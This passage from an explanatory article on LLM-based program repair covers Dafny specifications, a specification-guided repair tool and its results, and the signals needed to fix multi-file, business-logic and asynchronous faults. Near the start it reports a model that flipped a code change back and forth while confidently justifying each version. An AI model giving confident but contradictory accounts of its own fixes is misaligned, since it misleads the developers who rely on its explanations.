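Whole-file edits did less damage, and in the last row the model repaired programs slightly faster than it broke them. Some runs never settled on a final version. In one, the model changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back on the next pass, and explained both changes confidently.

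The study used only two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, so we can't tell from it how often a leading agent would do this. It still shows why even a bare pass or fail is valuable. Although that result gives little information about where a fault is, it lets the loop stop when the program works.

### A specification for every input

A formal specification can remove the gaps between tests. In Dafny, a programming language designed for mathematical proof, the rule for the shop's shipping charge might look like this, with amounts in cents:

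```
method Shipping(total: int) returns (cost: int)
  ensures total >= 5000 ==> cost == 0
  ensures total < 5000 ==> cost == 495
```

Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the code follows both rules for every possible total. It would reject the faulty comparison because an order of exactly €50 breaks the first rule, even if no test covers that amount.

*Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (Wu, Mendes and Abreu, 2025) describes a tool that uses such specifications to repair programs. The tool works out what must be true at each point in the code and marks lines where this conflicts with the specification. A model suggests a replacement for each marked line, with up to three attempts, and the verifier checks the whole program. In one example, a function for absolute values returned a negative number unchanged, and a model corrected the line to `return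 -x`.

The researchers planted 3,104 small arithmetic errors, one per program, and assumed that every specification was correct. The tool marked about half of the lines in the simpler programs and about 70% in the others. The marked lines included the faulty one in 89.7% of cases, but this rate overstates the tool's precision because it marked so many lines. GPT-4o mini repaired 74.2% of the programs, while Llama 3 and Mistral 7B repaired between 43% and 47%.

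Writing a specification takes skill, and the specification can contain mistakes too. Besides stating the required result, the writer often has to add hints that guide the proof, such as facts that stay true throughout a loop. Of the 782 original programs in the collection, 776 passed the verifier with all their annotations, but only 230 passed without these hints. Whoever specified the shipping rule would also have to know whether exactly €50 qualifies, which the faulty code got wrong.

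A less formal statement of what the fix should do can also help. With GPT-6-Luna, the add-on in *BRIEF* helped the repair tool ReinFix correctly fix 327 Defects4J bugs, up from 203. The share of passing patches that were wrong fell from 31% to 20%.

### The signal each hard fault needs

To catch **multi-file faults**, a test must follow a change through every part of the program it affects. For the shirt, the test would place an order and check both the basket and the invoice. An agent could write this test only if it had found that the invoice used the same price. A compiler could also help if the shop used a language with strict types and gave euros and cents different ones. It would then reject any code that mixed them, including code in the invoice file. Compiler errors and failed tests already help with scattered edits, though in the single-prompt BIRCH experiment they helped mostly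 with edits close together.

To fix a **business-logic fault**, the agent needs an expected result from someone who knows the rule or from a document that states it. Both refund patches run without error on the jacket-and-scarf order. If the shop's owner says which refund is right, the agent can write a test that rejects the wrong patch. Running the code can still help by uncovering an order for which the patches give different refunds, so the agent has a precise question to ask.

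Repairing **asynchronous faults** requires a record of the order of events that caused the failure and a rule that the result broke. For threads, a race detector or a controlled scheduler can supply much of that record. In the lamp example, the rule is that the shop must never sell more than it has in stock, which a programmer could add as an automatic check.

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) gives some evidence that strong models can use a detailed record of events. Models wrote specifications of how real systems change from one state to the next. For each change they got wrong, they were shown the state before, the action, the real system's next state and the next state their specification gave. Claude Opus and Claude Fable could use this record to correct their specifications, but the smaller Claude Haiku could not. The experiment was small, and the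 models were repairing specifications, not faulty programs. In the lamp example, the record would have to show both orders reading a stock of 1 before either one reduced it.
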